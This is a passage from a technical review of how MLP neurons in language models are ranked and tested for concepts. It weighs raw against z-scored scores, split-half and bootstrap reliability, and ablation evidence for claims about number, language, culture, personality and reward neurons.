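The researchers first checked this score against an earlier study that had identified neurons for arithmetic in layer 18. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. Forty random neurons from the layer's 14,336 would include fewer than one of these known neurons on average.

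They then repeated the search with seven other scores, using a million prompts each time. They counted a prompt as explained only if one group passed three tests within at least one layer. Setting the group to zero had to change the prediction substantially, as did setting almost all the MLP neurons in the same layers to zero. Keeping the group while removing the others had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. All the runs used the same 852,263 test prompts.

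| Score for choosing neurons | Does rescaling a neuron change it? | Prompts explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| \|h\| × gradient, most likely token | no | 9.94 |
| \|h\| × gradient, actual next token | no | 8.88 |
| \|h\| × gradient, gap between top two tokens | no | 8.74 |
| \|z-scored h\| × gradient | yes | 9.04 |
| Gradient alone | yes | 6.31 |
| \|h\| | yes | 2.72 |
| \|h\| · ‖w_out‖ | no | 2.74 |
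| \|z-scored h\| | no | 2.53 |
| Shuffled groups | – | 2.91 |

All the gradients in the table are absolute values. Adding a gradient made much more difference than standardising the activations. It raised the share from 2.72% to 9.94%, whereas standardising lowered the share to 2.53% without a gradient and to 9.04% with one. Weighting activations by the length of the output weights made almost no difference. If these lengths are similar for most neurons in a layer, the weighted and unweighted scores will select nearly the same neurons.

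Invariance to rescaling did not predict how well a score did. Z-scored activation, which is invariant, did worst, and z-scored activation × gradient, which is not, came second. The latter is not invariant because z-scoring removes the units from the activation but leaves them in the gradient. If we multiply a neuron's activation by ten, its z-score stays the same but its gradient falls to a tenth.

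Multiplying this score by the neuron's standard deviation would restore the invariance and give |h − μ| × |gradient|, the first-order estimate for mean ablation. Shilov and colleagues did not test that score, so the drop from 9.94% to 9.04% could come from the units of the gradient, from subtracting the mean, or from both.

The tests may favour raw activation × gradient, because they set activations to zero and the score estimates the effect of that change. A neuron whose activation stays at 8 would be more likely to be selected by the raw score, and could also pass the test of whether the model needs it. To reduce this problem, the researchers identified neurons that the raw score selected on more than 20% of prompts and kept them active during the tests. This accounts for neurons that are important almost everywhere, but not for smaller differences between zero and mean ablation.

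The results for scores without a gradient are hard to interpret because all three fell slightly below the shuffled baseline. The researchers made that baseline by taking the main method's successful groups and swapping neurons between them within each layer. It is stronger than a random choice of neurons because it still used neurons that activation × gradient had selected. The comparison shows that activation size alone was a poor way to find these groups, but it gives little evidence about whether raw or standardised size is better.

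The comparison also doesn't measure how much the rankings changed. The top five neurons by |h| and by z-scored |h| could be almost the same or entirely different, and in either case the resulting groups could explain about 2.6% of prompts. Measuring the overlap between the two lists for each prompt would show which.

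## How can an effect of normalisation be told from sampling noise?

Suppose the raw and standardised top-100 lists for one layer share only 40 neurons. Normalisation caused this difference, because both lists come from the same recorded activations. But many neurons near the cut-off may have almost equal scores, so a new sample of text might change the list just as much. The low overlap is evidence about the neurons themselves only if normalisation changes the list more than a new sample does.

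### Split-half agreement

Split-half agreement measures how much a ranking depends on the sample. A researcher randomly divides the texts in half, ranks the neurons on each half with the same score and the same normalisation, and compares the two rankings by top-k overlap or Spearman correlation. The split should keep documents whole, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as separate evidence. A single split can be unrepresentative, so averaging over several is better. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses ten random splits to measure how consistently an attribution method selects connections inside a model.

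To isolate the effect of normalisation, the researcher compares the raw ranking from one half of the data with the standardised ranking from the other half. This comparison is subject to the same sampling noise as the split-half comparison, but it also includes a change of normalisation.

Suppose a layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, and the raw top-100 list from one half of the data shares 40 neurons with the standardised top-100 list from the other half. Two random lists would share 0.7 on average. If two raw lists from different halves share 85 neurons, and so do two standardised lists, then changing the sample alone replaces 15 neurons. Changing the normalisation as well replaces 60, so most of the change comes from normalisation. But if lists from different halves share only 45 neurons under either normalisation, then changing the sample alone replaces 55, and changing the normalisation as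 well replaces only five more. Another random split could easily produce a difference of five, so this ranking would be too noisy to show whether normalisation matters.

A comparison with chance can't replace the split-half figure. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares the neurons that help detect text from different generators and finds a mean Jaccard index of 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected by chance. The lists therefore have something in common, but the comparison doesn't show how much of their disagreement is noise.

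Similar probe accuracy is weak evidence that two scores favour the same neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false medical answers from MLP neurons, using either the gate's output or a score that also includes the up-projection, the length of the output weight vector and a per-token normalisation. The two versions were almost always within 0.003 AUROC of each other. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on 500 random neurons reached 0.859, close to the best probe's 0.863.

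For correlations, a standard formula adjusts for noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it to test whether irrelevant context disturbs the same exam questions in different language models:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ · r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two rankings, estimated by the split-half correlation under each normalisation. If both reliabilities are 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.40 between raw and standardised rankings implies a true correlation of about 0.47. If both are 0.45, it implies about 0.89. The formula assumes that errors in the two rankings are independent, which is another reason to compute the rankings from different halves.

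Rankings from half the data are also noisier than the full ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of m equal samples combined from the reliability r of one:

m · r / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

With m = 2, a split-half correlation of 0.45 corresponds to 0.62 for the full dataset. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that such corrections are only approximate for rank correlations.

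### When scale alone makes a ranking repeatable

A ranking can have high split-half agreement even if it has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose that none of a layer's 768 hidden-state dimensions encodes plural number, but 100 of them have a standard deviation 100 times that of the others. In any finite sample, the mean activations for plural and singular nouns differ slightly by chance, and these differences are larger for dimensions that vary more. The same 100 dimensions therefore fill most of the raw top 100 in both halves, and the two lists share about 95 dimensions. After z-scoring, they share about 13, as two random lists of 100 would.

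A raw ranking can therefore look more stable than a standardised one even if it contains no information about plurals. A researcher can check for this by assigning the labels "plural" and "singular" at random. If the lists still share 95 dimensions, the agreement comes from scale.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds such checks into a method for reading how MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, respond to Python constructs such as the for loop. The score is a neuron's mean activation on prompts that contain the construct minus its mean on prompts where the same word has another role, such as "for" inside a string. Wilam keeps both this raw difference and a version divided by the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary code. Before being interpreted, the scores must exceed the 95th percentile of scores from shuffled labels and the 95th percentile of scores from comparing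 two halves of the same set.

Wilam generates the prompts from a written list of properties, so one can draw the whole set twice. The overlap between the top 5% of neurons in the two draws is the most one can expect from any other comparison, and chance alone would give an overlap of 0.05. The two draws share their core code patterns and differ only in the surrounding code, so their overlap may overestimate this maximum. Wilam resamples the patterns to account for the remaining variation.

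A standardised ranking also depends on how the standard deviations are computed. Wilam computes each one separately for different kinds of token and different positions in the prompt, and finds that coarser groupings select different neurons.

### Bootstrap intervals for ranks

Split-half agreement describes a whole list, but a researcher may want to know whether normalisation moved one neuron. A bootstrap can test this. The researcher draws texts at random with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, ranks the neurons again, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of a neuron's ranks is its bootstrap interval. If a neuron in 12th place has an interval from 5 to 30, it is clearly near the top. If the interval runs from 5 to 900, the neuron's rank is too uncertain to tell whether it belongs there.

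To compare two normalisations, the researcher computes a neuron's rank under each one on every resampled dataset and records the difference. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the change in rank. With thousands of neurons, though, some intervals will exclude zero by chance.

Bootstrap rankings agree more than rankings from two halves of the data, because all the resampled datasets come from the same texts. Even if the scores were pure noise, two bootstrap rankings would have a correlation of about 0.5. Nested samples have a similar problem. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The neurons selected using 10 programming problems had a Jaccard index of 0.58 with those selected using all 378, and using 100 problems raised it to 0.82. The smaller sets of problems were part of the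 full set, so selections from independent samples would probably agree less.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a change of method had more effect than resampling. A lasso probe selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict false answers. Across bootstrap samples, the selections had a mean Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset, so they shared roughly 62% to 82% of their neurons. When a ridge penalty replaced the lasso, a list of the same length contained at most 25% of the lasso's neurons. The lists were very short, with 22 neurons across three datasets, but a large change was to be expected because 19 of the 22 correlated strongly with other neurons, and the two penalties divide weight differently among correlated neurons.

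### How repeatable are single-neuron effects?

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) measured split-half agreement for the effects of removing MLP neurons from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The effect was the change in loss on the reasoning tokens of school-level maths problems. The split-half Spearman correlation was 0.059 for single neurons, which is almost no agreement. It was 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons, 0.781 for groups of 100, and above 0.8 for larger groups. For groups of three it was −0.366, which is too far below zero to reflect the true agreement, so these estimates are themselves noisy.

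The median effect of one neuron on the loss, 0.000024, was also too small to measure, because an alteration no larger than rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001.

Mishra concludes that importance cannot be located in single neurons because their effects cancel. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects added up to a negative number, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. Cancellation would explain this, but so would a small error common to all the individual measurements, because the sum includes that error 100 times.

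The rise in agreement with group size doesn't settle the matter either. If each neuron has a small, real effect and every measurement is equally noisy, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that agreement will rise from 0.059 for single neurons to 0.65 for groups of 30 and 0.86 for groups of 100. The observed figures are lower but rise in a similar way, so single neurons may have definite effects that this experiment was not precise enough to rank.

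Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found similarly weak agreement using an attribution score. Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when they list, for example, all the episodes of a television series. The researchers recorded six such loops in each of two models and, for each loop, ranked the MLP neurons in one layer by activation × gradient. The table gives averages over pairs of loops from the same prompt. The chance figures assume that every layer in a model has the same number of neurons.

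| Model | Spearman correlation | Top-100 overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.056 | 0.097 | about 0.010 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 0.205 | about 0.005 |

The rankings as a whole hardly agree, but the top-100 lists share far more neurons than random lists would. Each ranking comes from a single generated text, a much smaller sample than half a dataset. If the disagreement is all noise, averaging the scores over about 67 loops for E4B, or 29 for 31B, would raise the correlation to 0.8. Some of the disagreement may be real, however, because two loops can repeat different phrases.

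Both studies used scores that do not depend on the neurons' units, yet the rankings were still unstable.

Larger parts of a model, such as attention heads, are easier to rank than single neurons. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and found that their rankings on two sets of data had a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Heads can be harder to rank in other models. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one component of each head's output and found that the effects had a split-half correlation of 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M. They suggest treating effects as reliable above 0.6 and unresolvable below 0.3. Mishra's single neurons fall far below 0.3.

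Basavaraj and Kumar also measured how closely each head's output aligned with one of its inputs, and this measure had a split-half correlation of 0.99 in Pythia-160M. But the measured effects of ablating heads are noisy, so even a perfect relation between alignment and ablation effect would appear as a correlation of only about 0.65. The same limit applies to tests of whether raw or standardised scores better predict ablation effects, and both may seem to predict badly because of this noise.

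### Small groups with repeatable effects

Other experiments have found small groups of MLP neurons with clear effects. Besides the six neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose a word after "an", Shilov and colleagues describe nine neurons in the first seven layers that help form plurals in -s, and another nine that help choose between "there is" and "there are". Lazaridis and colleagues removed three of the 430,080 MLP neurons in Gemma 4 E4B, which reduced loops in 96 new generations from 18 to 2. Five random edits of the same size in the same layer all left more than 2 loops.

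These findings are compatible with Mishra's, partly because a Spearman correlation counts every neuron. Most neurons may have almost no effect on a given task, in which case their order is noise, even if a few at the top matter. Mishra's results suggest this, since removing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. The scores were therefore informative about the top group as a whole, although the effects of single neurons did not give a repeatable order.

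A neuron can also have a large effect on a narrow behaviour but a negligible effect on average. If removing it raises the loss by 0.1 on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by 0.00001, a tenth of Mishra's measurement limit. Shilov and colleagues look for effects on particular kinds of prediction, where these effects are easier to detect.

Selection also makes small groups look more dependable than they are. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the plural group on 100 prompts where the full group had already passed their tests, so the results show how the group works on prompts where it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. Lazaridis and colleagues also found that changing the sign of one neuron's output in a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, removed all 13 loops from the 128 generations they had used to choose the edit. On 96 new generations, the same edit reduced loops only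 from 6 to 4.

The E4B result is stronger, but its uncertainty depends on what the researchers resampled. Loops fell by 16.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 25.0 when they resampled generations. When they resampled the six prompts first, the interval was −2.1 to 49.0. The first interval accounts for variation between generations from these six prompts, while the second also accounts for variation between prompts.

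### What agreement between methods can show

A researcher might also check whether different ranking methods select the same neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* proposes two measures based on voting. AvgOverlap is the mean Jaccard index between one method's list of top neurons and each of the other methods' lists. NeuronVote also uses the order of the neurons, which get more points the higher the other methods rank them. These points determine a combined list, and NeuronVote is the Jaccard index between that list and the tested method's list.

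The paper compared six methods on hidden-state dimensions. The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The IoU method compares the tokens on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold with the tokens that have the concept.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
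| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The paper treats high agreement with other methods as a sign that a method finds informative neurons, but acknowledges that several similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a better one. Scale could create such a lobby, because the three highest-scoring methods all tend to favour large-scale neurons on raw activations. The Gaussian method, which does not depend on scale, had the lowest agreement, but that could also be because it avoids redundant neurons. Repeating the vote on z-scored activations would test whether scale is the reason.

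Methods that use the same sample also share its noise, so it is better to run them on different halves of the sample. Agreement between methods shows that a result doesn't depend on one formula, but it doesn't show that the model uses the neurons. Eswar and colleagues found that 65.9% of the rows their consensus ranking marked for removal at the 30% level were in the bottom 30% of both attribution rankings. Much of the consensus therefore reflected real agreement, but their ablation tests showed that even a stable score can be wrong about which rows matter.

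### Statistical guarantees

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far noise can distort a neuron's score. They study a different problem, which is to choose the best label for one neuron from a list of candidates. For AUROC, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's estimated score is within

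√( ln(2N/δ) / (2p(1 − p)n) )

of its true value, where N is the number of candidates, n is the number of examples and p is the share of examples with the concept.

The same argument works for one concept and N neurons. With 768 neurons, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.045 if half the examples have the concept. Two neurons whose AUROCs differ by more than 0.09 are then almost certainly in the right order. If only 1% of the examples have the concept, the limit is 0.23, which is too large to rank most neurons. The formula assumes independent examples, so tokens from the same document count for less. It works whatever the neurons' units are, because AUROC always lies between 0 and 1. A similar limit for a difference in raw means also requires knowing how large the activations can be.

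Yan and colleagues also use a bootstrap to find a set of plausible labels for each neuron. They label the neuron on 100 resampled datasets and keep the most common labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 results. Their guarantee on how often the set contains the right label assumes that this label is among the candidates and beats the others by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the resampled datasets as independent, although they all come from the same original data, so the set may contain the right label less often than guaranteed.

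The researchers tested the method only on vision models. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the most common label appeared in 67% of resamples on average with one labelling method and 79% with another. For the first labelling method, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the researchers recorded the activations once and reused them. Reusing activations can also save time when bootstrapping a neuron ranking.

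### A procedure for testing a ranking

The following steps separate the effect of normalisation from noise and then test which ranking is better.

1. State the claim. It should name the concept, the kind of neuron and the type of text, and specify whether the neurons encode the concept or the model uses them for it.
2. List the transformations that the claim should survive. A claim about what a neuron encodes should survive any rescaling of its activations. A claim about how a model uses a gated MLP neuron should survive function-preserving rescaling, including a sign flip. A claim about how much a neuron adds to the residual stream need not survive z-scoring, which removes the size of the activation.
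3. Set some documents aside for the final test. Split the rest into halves at least ten times, and rank the neurons on each half under each normalisation. Means and standard deviations should come from the same half as the ranking, and a probe with a penalty needs a new penalty for each normalisation.
4. Compare the overlap between normalisations with the split-half overlap under each of them, with chance, and with the overlap after shuffling the labels. If it is no lower than the split-half figures, collect more data before claiming an effect.
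5. Find the disputed neurons, which are near the top under one normalisation in most splits but not under the other. Ablate each disputed group on the documents set aside, and compare the damage with that from random groups of the same size.

The last step needs to test neurons in groups, because the effect of a single neuron may be too small to measure. The random groups also need to match the disputed neurons in more than number. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) ablated 0.5% of the MLP neurons in models that judge cognitive impairment from speech. Its first controls were random neurons from the same layers. It then added controls that were equally active, because removing any very active neuron may do more damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) tested whether large weights could explain its result by removing neurons with large weights. This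 harmed the model but did not cause the complete collapse that followed the removal of its selected neurons.

Matching neurons on activity is essential when the question is about normalisation, because neurons that rank high only on raw activations tend to have large activations. For MLP neurons, the best quantity to match is |h| times the length of the output weight vector, since rescaling does not change it.

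The number of random groups limits the strength of the evidence. With five groups, the selected neurons would do the most damage by chance one time in six. Huang used 1,000 random draws, which allows a p-value as low as 0.001, and the five heads chosen on one part of the data reached that p-value on the other part. If the neurons found only by z-scoring do more damage to the concept than their matched controls, and those found only on raw activations do not, the result supports the z-scored ranking for that concept. The opposite result would support the raw ranking.

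## Which claims about concept neurons hold up?

Researchers have reported concept neurons for numbers, languages, cultures, personality traits, rewards and false answers. The part-of-speech neurons of Sajjad and colleagues are the clearest case in which anyone ranked the same neurons on both raw and z-scored activations. For most other claims, we can only inspect the score to see whether it depends on a neuron's units. A score that doesn't depend on units can still mislead, because it may measure the wrong property or pick neurons that look selective only by chance.

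### Number neurons

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* covers 17 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of its MLP neurons at the number. They used some of the numbers to find the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with n, then measured that neuron's correlation on the rest. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98 in every model, far above what noise would produce. All 17 models therefore have at least one neuron that encodes the size of a number.

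It is less clear what shape these responses have. A monotonic neuron's activation keeps rising or keeps falling as n increases, while a bell-shaped neuron's activation peaks at a preferred number, as in the number neurons that biologists have found in brains. When the researchers ranked neurons by linear correlation with n, the top neurons were all monotonic. They then fitted a curve to each neuron's activation a:

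a ≈ β₀ + β₁n + β₂n²

They took the 30 neurons that this curve predicted best on held-out numbers. A neuron counted as bell-shaped if the curve explained over 0.15 more of the variance than a straight line and had its turning point between 5 and 36. Up to 43% of a model's top 30 were bell-shaped. Every model had hundreds or thousands of bell-shaped neurons among all its well-tuned ones.

A linear criterion misses such neurons because a straight line can't fit a peak. If a neuron's activation peaks at 20.5 and falls off equally on both sides, its correlation with n is exactly zero, even if the curve fits it perfectly.

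Z-scoring can't explain the change. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a constant multiplies β₀, β₁ and β₂ by the same constant, and adding a constant changes only β₀. Neither operation changes the share of variance that each fit explains or the turning point, −β₁/(2β₂). Each list would be the same on raw and z-scored activations, so the difference in shapes comes entirely from the criterion.

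The count of bell-shaped neurons may still depend on how the model's weights are written. The researchers recorded the product of the gate and the up-projection, whose sign is arbitrary because the weights can be rewritten to flip it without changing the model's function. Such a flip turns a peak into a trough. The paper's main text requires a peak, but its appendix mentions only a turning point. Counting peaks and troughs together would remove the problem.

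The exact percentages also depend on the cut-offs, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, a neuron that follows a perfect parabola with its peak at 5 passes the turning-point test, but it doesn't count as bell-shaped because a straight line explains 90% of its variance. Their claim that a linear ranking can't, by construction, return bell-shaped neurons is slightly too strong, because a parabola with its peak at 31.5 has a correlation of about 0.91 with n and still passes both tests. The absence of bell-shaped neurons from the linear lists is therefore an empirical finding about these models.

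A bell-shaped neuron might respond to particular digits rather than to the size of the number. To check this, the researchers wrote the numbers as words and correlated each neuron's response curve for digits with its curve for words. The average correlation for bell-shaped neurons was 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. It was lower in most Qwen models. The table gives the neuron results for each model, including the language results discussed next.

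| Model | Bell-shaped, % of top 30 | Digit–word correlation | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 0.7* |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 0.45 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0.46 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 0.38 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 3.7* |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.5* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17 | 0.64 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
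| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 0.64 | 8.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 0.65 | 9.8 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 0.69 | 8.8 | −4.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13 | 0.68 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4 | 27 | 0.59 | 4.6 | −0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 17 | 0.60 | 6.8 | 1.1* |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40 | 0.70 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 0.51 | 7.1 | 0.3* |

An asterisk marks an English value whose 95% interval lies above zero. All the Chinese intervals do.

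### Chinese and English neurons

For the language test, the researchers used 44 matched sentences in each language. They ranked MLP neurons by activation × gradient on 32 of them, set the top neurons for one language to zero, and measured the loss on the other 12. Selectivity is how much more this raised the loss in the target language than in the other.

Removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence but by only 0.5 on an English one. A rise of 10.7 means that the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 44,000 on average. Removing the English neurons hurt performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five models, and in the other 12 the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

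Part of this asymmetry might come from Chinese being more fragile. Suppose that removing important neurons of any kind raises the loss on Chinese by f more than on English. Then f raises Chinese selectivity and lowers English selectivity by the same amount, so it cancels when we add the two. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the values are 8.8 and −4.2, which add to 4.6. This sum was significantly positive in every model, so the two lists have different effects on the two languages, even where the English result alone is unclear.

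The researchers repeated the test on nine of the models with a different ranking. They took each neuron's highest activation in each sentence and compared the averages for the two languages. Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven of the nine models. Activation × gradient had given a significant English result in only five of the 17 models, so the new ranking changed the English result from not significant to significant in at least two.

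This change doesn't isolate the effect of units, because the second ranking also leaves out the gradient, which measures how much the model's prediction depends on the neuron. Activation × gradient is unaffected by function-preserving rescaling, while a difference in activations depends on each neuron's scale and sign. The researchers attribute the change to the difference between firing strongly and affecting the output. A third ranking by z-scored activation difference would have shown how much of the change came from scale.

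The intervals are also too narrow for a claim about Chinese neurons in general, because the researchers resampled the 12 test sentences but not the 32 they used to choose the neurons. A different set of 32 sentences could give a different list of neurons.

Many studies of language neurons use LAPE, the entropy of a neuron's firing rates across languages. Rescaling the neuron's activations doesn't change this score, but centring them can. When Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with a ranking by mean activation, they too changed what the score measured, not only its units.

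### Neurons for cultures

Zhao and colleagues tested how well a version of LAPE and several alternatives find neurons for particular cultures. They used three models that answer questions about images, and asked about local food, clothing and landmarks from 25 cultural groups. They asked every question in English to avoid selecting language neurons by mistake. For each culture, they used half of the questions to choose the top 1% of MLP neurons, then switched those neurons off and tested the model on the other half.

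The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. "Same" means the neurons and the questions belong to the same culture, and "other" is the average when they don't. "Firing rate" ranks neurons by how often they fire for the culture. "Difference from average" is the absolute difference between that rate and the neuron's mean rate over all cultures. "Top-two gap" is the difference between a neuron's two highest firing rates.

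| Score | Qwen2.5-VL, same | Qwen2.5-VL, other | Pangea, same | Pangea, other | LLaVA, same | LLaVA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | +0.96 | +1.07 | +1.00 | +0.89 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
| LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Difference from average | −4.64 | −1.31 | −4.20 | −1.34 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| Top-two gap | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.33 | −0.72 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

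In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, the last two scores found neurons that mattered much more for their own culture than for others. Random neurons changed accuracy by at most about one point. In LLaVA, the neurons LAPE selected caused the largest drop in accuracy, but the drop was the same for every culture, so it isn't evidence for culture neurons.

These results are stronger evidence than a high score alone, because the test questions were not used to choose the neurons. The 5.52-point drop is also large compared with its sampling error. Ablating the top-two-gap neurons changed 12.6% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers, so the standard error of the drop is at most about half a point if all 5,196 test questions count equally and are independent. The evidence that top-two gap is a better score than difference from average is weaker, since their same-culture effects differ by only 0.88 points.

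All four scores use only firing rates, so scale doesn't explain the large differences between the rows. Using a single invariant score would have been misleading here. For example, a researcher who tried only LAPE on Qwen2.5-VL could have concluded that the model has no culture neurons.

LAPE's poor result may be partly due to how Zhao and colleagues adapted it. They first selected one pool of low-entropy neurons for all cultures, at most five times as large as the final list. For each culture, they then took the neurons in the pool that fired most often. A neuron in the pool that fires often for every culture can appear on many lists. If the lists overlap heavily, disabling the neurons on any one of them would harm performance on every culture by a similar amount. The experiment is a fair test of this procedure, but it doesn't show that LAPE fails for languages.

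### Selectivity on new data

The number and language tests both used held-out data, and the 17-model audit shows what can happen without it. The researchers looked for the single MLP neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris. In a representative model, these neurons had a d′ (the standardised difference between the means) of about 6 on the data used to select them. On new data, d′ fell to about 2, and for several concepts it was lower than for made-up concepts.

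Rescaling doesn't affect d′, so z-scoring could neither cause nor prevent this fall. The fall comes from picking the best of very many neurons. Suppose a researcher compares 8 sentences about Paris with 10 others, using 100,000 independent neurons that respond to neither. If their activations are normally distributed, the best neuron will typically have a d′ of about 3 by chance. Selecting a real concept neuron from that many candidates also inflates its score by chance.

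A d′ of 2 is still a clear difference, but it doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. When the researchers fixed the most selective neurons at a chosen activation, the text got worse and didn't shift toward the concept. Adding a direction that combined many hidden-state dimensions did steer the text.

The audit did vary normalisation in its steering experiments, which concern directions rather than single neurons. With raw directions, the amount added to the residual stream ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length, depending on the model. Steering seemed to work better in larger models, but this trend disappeared when the researchers scaled every intervention to the stream's length. The trend also stopped being significant when they kept the raw units and changed only the measure of success, so the units alone did not create it.

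### Neurons for personality traits

Harada and Hamada looked for neurons that detect the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. They used the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, each belonging to one trait. They ranked MLP neurons by average precision, which depends only on the order of each neuron's activations, so z-scoring each neuron would not change the ranking.

Their interventions also did not depend on units. They boosted a neuron by setting it to the 99th percentile of its own activations on statements about the target trait, and suppressed one by setting it to the 1st percentile of its activations on the other statements. Both values change in proportion if the neuron is rescaled.

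With 60 statements, chance is a bigger concern than scale. If each trait has 12 statements, the probability that a random ordering puts statements about a given trait in all of the first five places is about 0.000145. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so about 67 would show this pattern by chance even if none encoded the trait. Harada and Hamada don't describe choosing the neurons on one set of statements and testing them on another.

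In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the researchers changed the top 30% of MLP neurons, or about 4,300. For some traits, a linear probe then detected the intended trait in more than 80% of cases. Changing the top 30% of neurons in the whole model shifted the label the model generated in at most about half of cases, and changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the label. The paper reports no comparison with random groups of neurons of the same size. The results show that these neurons can together influence the model's answer, but are weak evidence that any one of them is a neuron for extraversion.

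The lists for different traits overlapped much less than random lists would, which Harada and Hamada interpret as a sign of separate groups. The scoring method produces some of this separation, because statements about two traits can't both fill the top places in one neuron's ordering. A neuron with a high score for one trait therefore tends to have a lower score for the others.

### Neurons for rewards

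The hidden-state dimensions in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* are more vulnerable to differences in scale. The paper names two kinds by analogy with neuroscience: "value neurons", which predict whether the model will answer a problem correctly, and "dopamine neurons", which predict how much each paragraph of an answer raises or lowers the chance of success.

To find value neurons, the researchers trained a small network on the hidden state and ranked its dimensions by the sum of the absolute weights leading from each one. This score depends on a dimension's scale, as a linear probe's weights do. The paper describes z-scoring only for dopamine neurons, and it doesn't compare raw and z-scored rankings for either kind of neuron.

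One control suggests that scale is not the whole explanation. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the next token and ranked its dimensions in the same way. The two top-1% lists had a Jaccard index of only 0.007, close to the 0.005 expected by chance. If activation size largely determined the ranking, both networks should have favoured the same dimensions.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a different set of maths problems, fell by 40.2 points. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. General damage to the model would not easily explain this pattern.

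The researchers also zeroed the outlier dimensions that other studies had identified. In layer 2, removing Timkey and van Schijndel's rogue dimensions lowered accuracy on the first set of maths problems by 9.4 points, and removing massive activations didn't lower it at all. Outliers therefore don't explain the effect in that layer. But the largest effect was in layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%. Accuracy that close to zero could mean the model no longer produced coherent answers. The researchers report neither the outlier controls nor the factual-recall tests for layer 5. They list overlap with large activations as an open question, and thank Nell Watson for an independent replication without giving its results.

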